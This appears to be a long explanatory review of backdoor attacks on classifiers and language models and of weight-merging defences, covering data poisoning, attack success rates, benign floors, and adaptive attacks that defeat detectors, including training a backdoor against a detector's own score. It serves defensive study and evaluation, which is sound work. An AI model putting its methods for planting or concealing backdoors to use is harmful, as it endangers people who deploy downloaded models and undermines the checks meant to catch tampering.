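# Testing merging-based backdoor defences against attackers who know them

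## What are backdoors, model merging and adaptive attacks?

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a machine-learning model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as a word, a phrase, a style of writing or a pattern in an image. The model behaves normally on every other input, so someone who downloads it from a public repository has little reason to suspect it. Some defences merge the suspect model with others, either by averaging their weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) or by taking different layers from different models. Defenders hope that this removes the backdoor and keeps the useful behaviour. Merging takes little compute and requires no knowledge of the attack, and researchers have reported that it makes backdoors trigger much less often. It is less clear whether merging works as well against an attacker who expects it.

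Suppose a company wants to sort film reviews into positive and negative. It finds a classifier on Hugging Face, a public hub where anyone can upload models, tries it on a hundred reviews, likes the result and starts using it. But whoever uploaded the classifier trained it to answer "negative" whenever a review contains the rare word "cf". *Here's a Free Lunch* (Arora, He and colleagues, 2024), by its own account the first paper to propose merging as a cure for backdoors, tested merging on nearly this case. The test used BERT (a small pretrained language model), sentences from film reviews, rare words as the trigger and "negative" as the attacker's target.

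### How poisoned data creates a backdoor

Classifiers learn from labelled examples. An attacker can poison the data by adding the trigger to some of the training texts and labelling those texts "negative". A model trained on the mixture judges most reviews by their content, but it also learns to link the trigger to that label. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching* (Li, Arora and colleagues, 2025) describes this link as a shortcut, a spurious correlation that bypasses the ordinary task.

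Researchers usually state the amount of poisoned data as a poisoning rate, which *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) defines as the number of poisoned samples divided by the size of the whole poisoned training set. Arora and colleagues used rates from 1% to 20%, but mostly 20%, which is about 13,500 of their 67,349 training sentences. However, a tiny poisoning rate does not make a very large dataset safe. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues pretrained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that the attack needed roughly the same number of poisoned documents however large the training set was. They saw the same pattern in fine-tuning.

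Attackers also differ in how much of the training they control. Some only slip examples into a public dataset, and an honest developer may unknowingly train on that data and publish the resulting model. The uploader in the running example controls the data, the training procedure and the final weights. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), an early demonstration of backdoors in neural networks, assumes a similarly powerful attacker, who may change the training in any way or even set the weights by hand. Such an attacker has far more room to prepare for a defence than one who can only add data.

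### Why ordinary testing misses it

Gu and colleagues describe a user who accepts a model only if its accuracy on a held-out validation set reaches some target, so the attacker designs the backdoored model to meet that target. In their traffic-sign experiments, a yellow sticky note on a stop sign could trigger the backdoor, while accuracy on unmarked images fell by less than 1%. The US standards institute NIST (2025) notes that poisoning that degrades a model's overall performance shows up in standard metrics, whereas a backdoor affects a small set of inputs.

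To catch the backdoor by testing, the company would have to guess the trigger and include it in the test. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes this difficulty in terms of tokens, the words and word-pieces that a language model reads. One of the models in the study has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. Brute force is feasible for a single-token trigger, since trying every token in each of ten positive reviews takes about half a million runs of a small classifier. But there are 2.4 billion ordered pairs of tokens, and Khilar's worked example, "Quartz ledger:", is four tokens long. If the trigger is a writing style, there is no list of candidates to try.

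Nobody will find a well-chosen trigger by accident either. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) explain in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* that attackers favour rare words because a common one such as "the" would set off the backdoor on unrelated texts, where somebody would notice, and later training would probably overwrite the backdoor.

### Attack success rate, the benign floor and clean accuracy

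The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. For the film-review classifier, Kurita and colleagues give the formula under an older name, the label flip rate:

ASR = (positive reviews with the trigger that the model calls negative) ÷ (all positive reviews with the trigger)

The count includes only positive reviews. Any decent classifier would label a negative review containing "cf" as "negative", so including such reviews would count correct answers as successes for the backdoor.

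Even so, a model without a backdoor does not score zero, because it misjudges some positive reviews anyway. Its ASR on the same triggered inputs is the benign floor. If an evaluator puts "cf" into 1,000 positive reviews and a clean model calls 86 of them negative, the floor is 8.6%, which is the figure that Arora and colleagues measured for rare-word triggers on film reviews. They treat it as an approximate lower bound on what a defence can achieve. Their clean models show how widely it varies with the trigger and the task (all figures are ASR in per cent):

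| Trigger | Film reviews (SST-2) | Offensive posts (OLID) | News topics (AG News) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 8.6 | 33.3 | 0.6 |
| An inserted sentence | 3.8 | 39.3 | 0.6 |
| A fixed sentence structure | 16.8 | 58.3 | 4.0 |
| Substituted synonyms | 21.5 | 50.3 | 1.4 |
| Words that already lean towards the target label | 41.4 | 30.7 | 3.9 |

A news classifier rarely labels other stories as sport, the target label, so its floor is close to zero. The offensive-post detector misses many offensive posts even without an attacker, so its floor is higher. Triggers that rewrite a sentence probably also change how a model without a backdoor classifies it.

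Raw ASR is therefore hard to interpret alone. After merging, one of Arora and colleagues' film-review models still had an ASR of 47.5% against the label-leaning words, but that was only 6 points above the floor. On QNLI, a dataset of questions paired with sentences that may answer them, a merged model had a lower ASR of 28.9% against an inserted sentence, but this was a worse result because it was 17 points above the floor of 11.7%. An ASR below the floor doesn't indicate extra safety, since a defence can cause it by, for instance, making the model reluctant to answer "negative" at all.

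The floor also helps check how an evaluator built the triggered test set. Li and colleagues report that a clean image classifier with 98.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten equal classes, assigned 10.1% of images with an added pattern to the attacker's class. The rate would be about one tenth if the test set included pictures that already belong to that class. According to the paper, the test set excludes them, so the figure may have another cause, but such a high floor for such an accurate model needs an explanation before anyone compares defences against it.

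Clean accuracy is accuracy on ordinary test inputs, without a trigger, so it cannot reveal the backdoor. In the film-review experiments of Li and colleagues, a clean model and the backdoored models both scored 95.9%, while their ASRs for rare-word triggers were 4.1% and 100% respectively. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) treats clean accuracy as a measure of how far a model keeps its original utility in normal use. Clean utility in the full sense covers everything users want from the model on ordinary inputs, which is little more than accuracy for a two-way classifier but much more for a chat assistant. Somebody also has to choose how large a loss still counts as "preserved" utility.

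### Fine-tuning as an update, and what merging requires

Developers seldom train a sentiment classifier from nothing. They take a pretrained model, which has learned general patterns of language from a large body of text, and fine-tune it, that is, train it further on labelled reviews. Write W₀ for one matrix of weights in the pretrained model and W for the same matrix afterwards. Then

W = W₀ + ΔW

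and the update ΔW is, as Khilar notes, exactly what the fine-tuning did to that matrix. In the company's classifier most of ΔW presumably serves the sorting of reviews. Somewhere in it is whatever implements the trigger.

Model merging builds one model from the weights of several, usually without retraining. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, distinguish it from an ensemble, which runs several models side by side and pools their answers: a merged model costs no more to run than any one of its sources. The simplest rule, weight averaging (WAG), takes the mean of each weight across n models. When all n started from the same W₀, the result is

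W′ = W₀ + (ΔW₁ + … + ΔWₙ) ÷ n

so the pretrained part comes through whole and each update enters at a fraction of its strength. Module switching takes each layer, or part of a layer, whole from one source model, following a switching plan, the table that says which model supplies which module. Layer shuffling leaves the source of each layer to chance and keeps the layers in their positions.

Both rules require the models to share an architecture, because each weight must have a counterpart of the same shape in the same place. *Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?* (2026) finds that merging methods overwhelmingly assume the same architecture and initialization, and often the same tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens). Arora and colleagues' defence also requires the models to do the same task, so a sentiment classifier must be merged with other sentiment classifiers.

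The shared starting point also matters because the hidden units inside a layer have no natural order. Reordering them, and adjusting the connections on either side to match, doesn't change the function the network computes. Suppose two small networks each have one unit that responds to praise and one that responds to complaint, but in opposite positions. Averaging the networks gives two identical units that respond equally to praise and complaint, so the merged network can't tell them apart. A layer of only ten units has 3,628,800 possible orders, and nothing makes two networks that began from different random weights end up with the same one. Song and Zheng give this as the reason plain averaging typically ruins independently trained networks. Fine-tuning from a common pretrained model avoids the problem because pretraining has already given each unit its role. *Model Merging* (2026) likewise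 reports that models with a common base are much better connected than models from different random starts, meaning that error stays low along the straight line between their weights.

Song and Zheng also state a bound on the harm. Let ℓ be the loss (the error that training minimises), θ₁ and θ₂ the full sets of weights of two models, and β a limit on how sharply the loss surface curves. Then

ℓ(average of θ₁ and θ₂) − ½[ℓ(θ₁) + ℓ(θ₂)] ≤ (β ÷ 8) × ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

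If the models are twice as far apart, the bound allows four times the damage. Fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a little, so models that start from the same weights stay close together. Merging usually requires this shared start, but not always, because researchers have methods for matching up the hidden units of two networks before averaging them. The bound explains only why a merged model should still sort reviews correctly, so a separate argument is needed for why merging should remove a backdoor.

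### What the defender has

The company has the classifier's weights and can inspect or change any of them, but it lacks the training data and does not know the trigger or the target label. Li and colleagues allow their defender 20 to 50 clean examples per class and at least one other model from a related domain, which may also be backdoored. *Unmasking Backdoors* also gives the defender a private set of clean examples but no trusted clean pretrained model. Plain averaging requires no data; the defender uses the examples to check the result or to choose between several merged candidates.

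The defender merges the suspect model with partner models, which come from the same kind of source. Arora and colleagues took eight sentiment classifiers from Hugging Face, without detailed information about their training, and merged a backdoored model with each of the 28 possible pairs. The method still works if a partner has a backdoor of its own, as long as the trigger differs. Collusion, where several of the merged models carry the same backdoor, is harder to defend against.

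A defender in this position cannot compute the ASR, because without the trigger it has no triggered inputs to test. Researchers who report an ASR have usually planted the backdoor themselves and then tested the defence, though Arora and colleagues also tried merging on poisoned language models downloaded from a Trojan detection competition, which they knew little about. The company must rely on other people's experiments and on how closely the attacks in them resemble the one it faces. With its own hundred reviews, it can measure clean accuracy only in steps of one percentage point.

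### Fixed and adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed to beat a defence the attacker knows about, while a fixed attack is designed without regard to the defence being tested. In the example, the fixed attacker trains a classifier that responds to "cf" and uploads it. The adaptive attacker expects the company to merge the classifier with others and designs the backdoor to survive merging. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that tests against non-adaptive attacks are "of very limited utility", because existing attacks have only been tried against existing defences and may fail against a new one for incidental reasons. They were writing about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model that has not been tampered with. NIST cites a later project in that field that got past 13 published defences with attacks designed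 for each. Backdoors are planted earlier, during training, so the adaptive attacker usually has to finish the backdoor before the company merges anything and cannot adjust it afterwards.

The word "adaptive" means little unless the evaluator specifies what the attacker knows. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), which studies a different kind of attack, specifies an adaptive attacker who knows the defence's inputs, prompts and decision rules, has no access to its weights, and may query the defended system for up to ten rounds. Carlini and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the whole method, following Kerckhoffs' principle from nineteenth-century cryptography. They let a defender keep a small secret if the defender can easily replace it and the attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. For a merging defence, an attacker might know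 five things.

- That the defender merges at all. The idea has been public since at least 2024, so an evaluation should grant this.
- The merge rule, such as averaging or module switching. The code for both is public, and a defence that depends on hiding the choice between a few well-known rules has very little to hide.
- The partner models. If only a handful of classifiers on the hub share the suspect's architecture and task, the attacker can download the same handful. An attacker who uploads some of them as well can bring about collusion.
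- The switching plan. Li and colleagues search for a plan using only the architecture, so one published plan fits every model of that design. A fresh search from another random seed gives a different plan after 2.6 hours on a desktop processor for two models, which makes the plan replaceable. It stays secret only while the merged weights do: every module in a switched model is an exact copy from one source, and anyone with the merged model and its sources can read the plan off.
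- The defender's clean data. The company can keep its hundred reviews private, but film reviews are everywhere. Kurita and colleagues separate an attacker who has the victim's own fine-tuning data from one who has only a similar public dataset, and their strongest attacks on film reviews succeeded almost every time in both cases. Those attacks targeted fine-tuning and not merging, so the result carries over only as a warning against counting on private data for protection.

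## Do defences that stop fixed attacks also stop attackers who know them?

Defences that stop fixed attacks often fail against attackers who know them. Researchers who designed attacks for particular published defences have beaten most of the defences they tried, first those against adversarial examples and later those against backdoors. Several recent backdoor defences have passed adaptive tests, but in most of those cases the defence's designers also chose or designed the attack.

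### From a test result to a security claim

An evaluator who runs six known attacks against a defence learns the ASR for those six. Their average would be a fair forecast if the company's attacker picked a method at random from the same list. An attacker who has read about the defence will pick whatever works best against it, or build something new. A security claim therefore has to cover the worst attack within a stated budget:

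worst-case ASR = max ASR(D(Mₐ)), over all attacks a in A for which U(D(Mₐ)) ≥ u

Here A is the set of permitted attacks, Mₐ is the model that attack a produces, and D(Mₐ) is what the company deploys after applying the defence, for instance the merged classifier. U measures clean utility, and u is the lowest value the company accepts. The condition on U leaves out attacks that ruin the classifier, because the company would notice and discard it. But a defence that ruined every model would leave no attacks to count, so it would appear to stop them all. The company must therefore also check that a classifier that was not attacked still reaches u after the defence.

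Evaluators have to state in writing what the attacker knows, which data and models it controls, and how much computing it can use. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) argue against artificial limits on the attacker's computing, because a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second.

Tests can only find a lower bound on the highest attack success rate (ASR) that an informed attacker can reach. One successful attack refutes a claim of robustness, but a better attack may exist even if every attack tried has failed. Informed attackers can also use fixed attacks, so their highest ASR is at least that of the best fixed attack. If an adaptive test gives a lower ASR than some fixed attack did, the evaluator has not found the worst case.

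The set A should include attackers who know the method. A company cannot measure how well it is keeping a method secret and may never learn that the secret is out. Secrecy is also likely to fail when the defence becomes worth attacking, because by then many people use it. Athalye and colleagues would assume that every attacker at least knows the model's architecture and training algorithm and can query the system. If a defence makes random choices, they let the defender hide the choices but not the distribution they are drawn from.

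### The record on adversarial examples

Such tests have the longest history in research on adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model, but none had a mathematical proof. Attackers usually find adversarial examples by following the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the model's error. Seven of the defences made the gradient useless without removing the adversarial examples, and the researchers found them in other ways. Their attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially. The two defences that held up both rely on adversarial training, which means training the model on adversarial examples, and one of them was claimed to reach only about 16% accuracy under attack.

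Thermometer encoding, one of the broken defences, had already passed an adaptive test. It turns each pixel's brightness into a row of ones and zeros, and its designers had built an attack for that format, which reduced accuracy to 50%. Athalye and colleagues reduced it to 0% under the same limit on changes to the images. The designers had also reported 80% accuracy when they combined the encoding with adversarial training. The new attack reduced that to 30%, below the 47% that adversarial training achieved alone.

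Another defence, like layer shuffling, relies on random choices that the attacker cannot see. It resizes and pads each image at random before classifying it. Its designers tried an attack tuned to a small fixed set of these choices, which left accuracy at 32.8%, and dismissed a stronger version as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues optimised their attack for the average over all the random choices. Accuracy fell to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the model got the image wrong ten times out of ten. Hiding the random choices gave no protection once the attacker knew how the defender made them. A backdoor attacker would face a harder problem, because they must build a backdoor that works across the possible choices before the defender makes them.

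Adaptive tests then became normal. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), the project that NIST cites, reports that almost no defence had one in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. The researchers attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had passed adaptive tests by their own authors. They pushed the accuracy of all thirteen well below what had been claimed, and in most cases the defended model ended up no better than an undefended one. A common mistake in the original tests was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

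Tramèr and colleagues chose their 13 defences to illustrate different ideas, so the fact that they broke all 13 doesn't show how often defences fail in general. They did report every defence they selected, so they didn't leave out any that withstood their attacks. Defences for language models fared similarly. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues got past 12 defences against malicious prompts, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

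Attackers who know a defence do not always defeat it. Adversarial training is the best-known defence to have withstood them. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes it as robust in practice, but it has substantial drawbacks. It scales poorly to large models, protects only against the kind of change it was trained on, and reduces accuracy on clean inputs.

It is less clear how far this record applies to backdoors. Someone making adversarial examples can study the finished, defended model and search for a new weakness on every input, whereas the uploader has to finish the backdoor before the merge. That restriction might make a merging defence harder to beat, so the tests on backdoor defences matter more here than those on adversarial examples.

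### Backdoors that hide from clustering

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025 and found that researchers almost never tested the defences against attackers who knew them. Researchers had tested over 73% of the defences on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, both collections of very small images. When Abad and colleagues retested some of the defences on harder datasets and with stealthier attacks, the defences did much worse than the original papers had claimed. All five attacks were existing, commonly used ones, so results from one fixed test may not hold even in other fixed tests.

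*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that nobody can tell poisoned examples from clean ones without assuming something about the data or the attack. Every defence therefore rests on an assumption, and an attacker who knows the assumption can start by trying to violate it.

One popular assumption is that a model trained on poisoned data gives the poisoned images in a class quite different internal features from the genuine ones. These features are the lists of numbers that the model's layers compute from each input, and they usually do form separate clusters for the two groups. A defender can therefore train a model on the suspect data, find the odd cluster, delete those images and train again.

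*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) tests whether an attacker can avoid forming that cluster. The attacker knows that the defender will look for clusters, and controls a few hundred of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 but not the training itself. The attack, Adaptive-Blend, builds on Blend, a fixed attack that overlays a faint pattern on the image. It aims to make the backdoor depend partly on the image's ordinary content, so that poisoned and clean features mix. The table shows, in per cent, the share of poisoned images that each defence found and the ASR after retraining.

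| Defence | Blend: poison found | Blend: ASR | Adaptive-Blend: poison found | Adaptive-Blend: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 89.0 | – | 76.5 |
| Spectral Signature | 53.8 | 58.6 | 13.3 | 62.0 |
| Activation Clustering | 0.0 | 87.8 | 0.0 | 76.0 |
| SCAn | 0.0 | 87.8 | 0.0 | 78.2 |
| SPECTRE | 96.4 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 69.0 |

SPECTRE reduced the average ASR of the study's six fixed attacks to 3.1%, with a maximum of 7.7%, but the ASR of Adaptive-Blend was still 69.0%. Clean accuracy after retraining was 91.4% for Adaptive-Blend and 91.7% for Blend, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the difference. Activation Clustering and SCAn found none of the poisoned images even in the fixed version, so we can learn little about adaptation from their results.

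Concealment makes the attack less effective. Without any defence, Adaptive-Blend has a lower ASR than Blend, and its ASR dropped to 56.5% at the strongest concealment setting Qi and colleagues tried. The setting also affects how well SPECTRE appears to work. After the defence, ASR was 29.2% at the weakest setting and 78.2% at a setting four times as strong, so an evaluator who tested only the weakest would have greatly underestimated the attack.

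These results show that the assumption can fail, but not that it always does. Adaptive-Blend became easier to spot when Qi and colleagues raised the number of poisoned images to 1,000. Someone who knows which images carry the trigger can still see a difference between those images and the rest, so a better detector might find it too. *TED-LaST* (2025) reports a similar weakness in defences that inspect individual inputs. Each defence measures some property of the model's response, and an attacker who knows this can make triggered inputs look ordinary on that property.

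Adaptive-Blend and its companion, Adaptive-Patch, were built to defeat clustering. Merging does not use clustering, so running either attack unchanged against a merging defence would come close to the mistake that Tramèr and colleagues describe.

### Defences that passed adaptive tests

*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) reports one of the better results. Its detector examines a finished model. For each class, it searches for an input that the model assigns to that class as strongly as possible, while penalising resemblance to the class's ordinary features, which it learns from ten clean images per class. Little should remain after that penalty in a model without a backdoor, whereas in a backdoored model the trigger's contribution remains and makes the target class stand out.

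The detector caught Adaptive-Blend, run with its original settings, 98% of the time. But that attack is designed to hide poisoned images from someone inspecting the training data, and this detector doesn't use that data. A variant designed for the same evaluation, Adaptive-Blend-2, targets the assumption behind the detector, which is that a trigger looks unlike the target class. The target class was "dog", and the trigger came from a picture of a dog's face. The strength of the overlay was increased in seven steps. At the strongest, the attack success rate was 100%, and the detector still caught 90% of cases.

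This is a serious attempt because it attacks the right assumption and varies the strength, but it covers only one target class on one dataset, and neither attack trained the model directly against the detector's score. The paper's own fixed attacks were also harder to detect. The detector caught only 36% of models with Bpp, a backdoor that subtly reduces the range of colours in an image. It caught 20% of models with WaNet, which slightly warps the image, when the backdoor affected only one source class. Both backdoors had an ASR above 90%, and clean accuracy was within about one point of clean models' accuracy.

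Yang and colleagues explain that they used the lowest poisoning rate at which each attack still worked, and that the detector does much better at higher rates. But the attacker chooses the poisoning rate, so the low rate belongs in the set A. A backdoored model that the detector misses keeps its full attack success rate. The worst case in this paper therefore comes from the fixed attacks, and the good results against adaptive attacks don't limit how bad it can be.

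In *DUP* (AAAI 2026), Hu, Ding and colleagues defend language models by flagging suspicious inputs and training the model to abandon its old answers on them. They flag an input if its features lie far from those of clean text or change unusually from layer to layer. For the adaptive test, they used a 2022 technique that pulls the features of poisoned examples towards those of clean ones, and applied it to four kinds of trigger in BERT on film reviews. This raised the highest ASR after the defence from 5.8% to 12.3%, both for a trigger based on writing style.

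It is hard to tell how demanding this test was. Hu and colleagues show the attack at only one strength, and they report ASR only after the defence, so readers cannot see how well the altered backdoors worked before the defence was applied. The attack targets the distance between features but not the layer-to-layer score. They credit that score with keeping the defence effective, but in their earlier experiments on BERT, removing it changed detection by about one percentage point at most. They do not report the adaptive test without it.

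The DUP results also lack a benign floor. After DUP, ASR under the adaptive attack was 3.5% for rare-word triggers and 8.4% for sentence-structure triggers, both well below the floors that Arora and colleagues measured for such triggers on film reviews. If the floors in the two set-ups are similar, we can learn little from these low rates about how much of the backdoor remains.

*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) reports the most complete success. Its defence relies on models learning poisoned examples faster than clean ones. It cut ASR from 99.99% to 0% on CIFAR-10 against an attack designed to slow the learning of poisoned examples. The attacked model's clean accuracy was 88.2% without the defence and 94.5% with it. A user with a strict accuracy target might have rejected the undefended model for its low accuracy, which suggests that a more careful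 attacker could have done better.

### When authors attack their own defence

Authors had a conflict of interest when testing the three defences above. They chose or built the attacks, and their papers were more attractive if those attacks failed. A low attack success rate can come from a weak attack or a strong defence, and even an author acting in good faith has little reason to investigate which one caused it. Authors also know their own defence better than anyone, which ought to make them good at breaking it, but Tramèr and colleagues beat thirteen defences, almost all of which had already been tested in this way by their own authors.

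People who set out to break defences have the opposite incentive, since a paper about a failed attack is hard to publish. But their successes are easier to check, because others can repeat a working attack. Tramèr and colleagues released their code and contacted the group behind every defence. All of the groups acknowledged that the attacks worked except one, which did not reply.

Khilar is a useful exception because he kept attacking his own detector until it failed, even after it had withstood two kinds of adaptive attack. The detector uses a model's weights to identify one of the trigger's tokens, and it succeeded on all 14 ordinary backdoors. It still succeeded on 12 of 14 when attackers avoided changing the layers it reads, and on 10 of 12 when they retrained those layers on clean data as camouflage.

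Instead he added the detector's own score to the training objective as a penalty, so that the model learned the backdoor while keeping the score low. The detector failed on both models at every penalty strength he tried, while ASR stayed at 100% and clean accuracy did not change. The sample is small, and the models have well under a billion parameters. The trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places that the detector reads, so the detector may be repairable. But this attack was the most direct one available, more direct than Yang and colleagues' two adaptive attacks or the one in *DUP*.

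Khilar cites cryptographic results showing that, for certain kinds of network, an attacker who sets the weights directly can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection of those weights will reveal. These results do not rule out merging as a defence, because merging does not require finding the backdoor. However, it relies on the assumption that combining models disrupts the backdoor more than it disrupts the ordinary task, and an informed attacker would try to make that assumption false.

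## Why does averaging model weights weaken a backdoor?

Averaging weakens a backdoor because all the merged models have learned the ordinary task, but usually only one has learned the backdoor. Arora and colleagues expected the backdoor to lose its influence in the merged model because it would be in the minority. Their experiments and later ones mostly support this, but the number of models a defender needs depends heavily on the trigger, the partner models and how the attacker trained the suspect model.

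### How averaging dilutes a backdoor

With n models that share the pretrained weights W₀, weight averaging (WAG) keeps W₀ whole and reduces each model's update to 1/n of its strength. Suppose each update consists of a part S that all the models learned and a part R that only that model learned. If Rₚ belongs to the suspect model and R₁ to Rₙ₋₁ belong to its partners, the merged weights are

W′ = W₀ + S + (Rₚ + R₁ + … + Rₙ₋₁) ÷ n

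Averaging keeps the shared part S at full strength but shrinks the backdoor, which belongs to Rₚ, to 1/n of its original strength. Real updates don't divide so neatly. *Backdoor Vectors* (Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) compared the updates of image classifiers fine-tuned for the same task and found a cosine similarity of about 0.55, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The updates had a lot in common, but averaging must also dilute some of what each model learned about the task.

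Averaging a suspect model with other models weakens the backdoor with little loss of clean accuracy only if the other models were also trained on the task. *Fine-mixing* (2022) describes an earlier defence that puts some of the original pretrained weights back into the suspect model and then fine-tunes it on a little clean data. Restoring more of the pretrained weights removes more of the backdoor but also lowers clean accuracy, presumably because the pretrained model was never trained to classify reviews.

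A toy example shows why ASR can fall abruptly. The numbers are illustrative. Let the margin be a classifier's score for "negative" minus its score for "positive", so that it answers "negative" when the margin is above zero. For one particular positive review, every model gives a margin of −2 without the trigger, and in the suspect model the trigger adds 6. After averaging, the trigger adds only 6 ÷ n:

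margin = −2 + 6 ÷ n

| Models merged (n) | Added by the trigger | Margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | +4 | negative |
| 2 | 3 | +1 | negative |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | tie |
| 4 | 1.5 | −0.5 | positive |

Merging two models halves the trigger's strength, but the trigger still flips the prediction. If every positive review had a margin of −2, ASR would be 100% with two models and zero with four. Real reviews have different margins. For example, an enthusiastic review with a margin of −4 is safe after merging two models, whereas a lukewarm one with a margin of −0.5 needs more than twelve. ASR therefore falls over a range of n, and steeply where many reviews have similar margins.

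The example assumes that the margin changes in proportion to the weights, which is only roughly true of a neural network. When one layer follows another, their weights multiply, and the result includes the product of their updates, ΔW₂ΔW₁. Averaging shrinks a backdoor's contribution to that term to 1/n² instead of 1/n. Li and colleagues measured the term in the attention layers of RoBERTa-large, a language model with 24 layers, and found that on average it was less than 4% of the size of the terms that shrink to 1/n. This supports the assumption for one pair of weight matrices inside each layer, but not for the whole network.

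Pawlak and colleagues tested the idea on whole image classifiers. They subtracted a clean model's weights from a backdoored model's weights and added different multiples of the difference back to the clean model. As the multiple grew, ASR rose sharply and clean accuracy hardly changed. Averaging the backdoored model with n − 1 copies of that clean model would give exactly the multiple 1/n, so the experiment is close to a direct test of dilution. They still list the assumption that updates add up linearly as a limitation.

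Task arithmetic, a common alternative to averaging, adds all the updates together and multiplies the sum by a factor λ, which the defender usually tunes on validation data. Averaging is the case λ = 1/n. A defender who merges ten models with λ = 0.3 leaves three times as much of the backdoor as averaging would, and may not notice because the defender tunes λ only for clean accuracy.

### What the first experiments found

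Arora and colleagues ran their main experiments with BERT on SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences. They trained one clean model and five backdoored ones, each with a different trigger, and merged them in several combinations. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent. Researchers usually call the rare-word attack BadNet.

| Trigger | No defence | With one clean partner | Five backdoored models | All six models | Benign floor |
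|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words (BadNet) | 100.0 | 59.3 | 17.3 | 12.7 | 8.6 |
| An inserted sentence | 100.0 | 34.7 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| A fixed sentence structure | 95.7 | 38.5 | 20.6 | 19.2 | 16.8 |
| Substituted synonyms | 97.9 | 66.1 | 37.2 | 32.0 | 21.5 |
| Words that lean towards the target label | 81.5 | 58.0 | 48.6 | 47.5 | 41.4 |
| Average | 95.0 | 51.3 | 25.5 | 23.1 | 18.4 |

Clean accuracy was about 93% in every merge, at least as high as in the backdoored models on their own. Merging with one clean model left more than half of the BadNet attacks working. Merging all six models brought the attack success rate to within 5 points of the floor on average, although attacks using synonyms were still more than 10 points above it.

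Merging five backdoored models was a far better defence than merging a backdoored model with one clean partner. Arora and colleagues conclude that partners need not be trustworthy, but their comparison changes both the number of models and whether the partners are clean. Li and colleagues later held the number constant by merging RoBERTa-large models two at a time. BadNet's attack success rate (ASR) on film reviews was 39.3% with a clean partner and between 56.3% and 74.0% with a partner that had a different backdoor. For each of the other three triggers, no backdoored partner gave a lower ASR than the clean one. So a backdoored partner can still help, but a clean one is better. This might be because all the backdoors had the same target label, "negative".

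The six-model merge also worked on other tasks, though less consistently. Average ASR was 2.8% on news topics (floor 2.1%), 50.5% on offensive posts (floor 42.4%) and 26.5% on QNLI, the question-and-sentence dataset (floor 15.4%). The merged QNLI model's ASR was therefore still about 11 points higher than a clean model's.

Merging with just one other model was enough to largely remove some backdoors. When Arora and colleagues merged a poisoned instruction-following language model with a clean one, ASR dropped from 92% to 18%, against a floor of 15%. For a model from the Trojan detection competition that was trained to produce a particular harmful text, ASR dropped from 98.5% to 2%. In terms of the toy example, these triggers probably added less than twice the clean margin.

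### Partner choice and training length

The film-review company can't expect to find partner models trained on the same sentences as the suspect model. Arora and colleagues tested this case by merging the backdoored SST-2 models with clean models trained on three other collections of reviews, IMDB (films), Yelp (local businesses) and Amazon (products). The ASR, in per cent, was as follows:

| Clean partners | Rare words (BadNet) | An inserted sentence | Substituted synonyms |
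|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 99.5 | 99.4 | 89.9 |
| Yelp | 84.8 | 72.9 | 82.3 |
| Amazon | 78.0 | 23.9 | 68.8 |
| IMDB and Yelp | 53.8 | 30.5 | 62.0 |
| IMDB and Amazon | 45.8 | 10.5 | 49.0 |
| Yelp and Amazon | 22.3 | 6.2 | 44.7 |
| All three | 13.1 | 5.1 | 36.9 |

When the IMDB model was the only partner, merging did almost nothing against the first two triggers. Clean accuracy was between 90.7% and 92.0% in all these merges, so the company could not have used it to tell whether the backdoor had survived. The IMDB model was the worst single partner even though it was the only one trained on film reviews, so a similar subject is evidently a poor guide to how well a partner will dilute a backdoor.

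The 1/n rule alone cannot explain these differences, since merging with any single partner halves the suspect model's update. The result also depends on how the partner responds to the triggered review. In the toy example, the merged margin is the average of the two models' margins on that review. The suspect model gives +4, so a partner that gives −2 leaves a margin of +1 and the attack succeeds. A more confident partner that gives −6 would lower the margin to −1 and stop the attack, while a less confident one that gives −0.5 would leave it at +1.75. The IMDB model may have been less confident on SST-2's short sentences, or its fine-tuning may have moved its weights less, but Arora and colleagues report neither quantity. Adding the IMDB model alongside the Yelp model still reduced BadNet's ASR from 84.8% to 53.8%, so even a weak partner helps once the backdoor is near its threshold.

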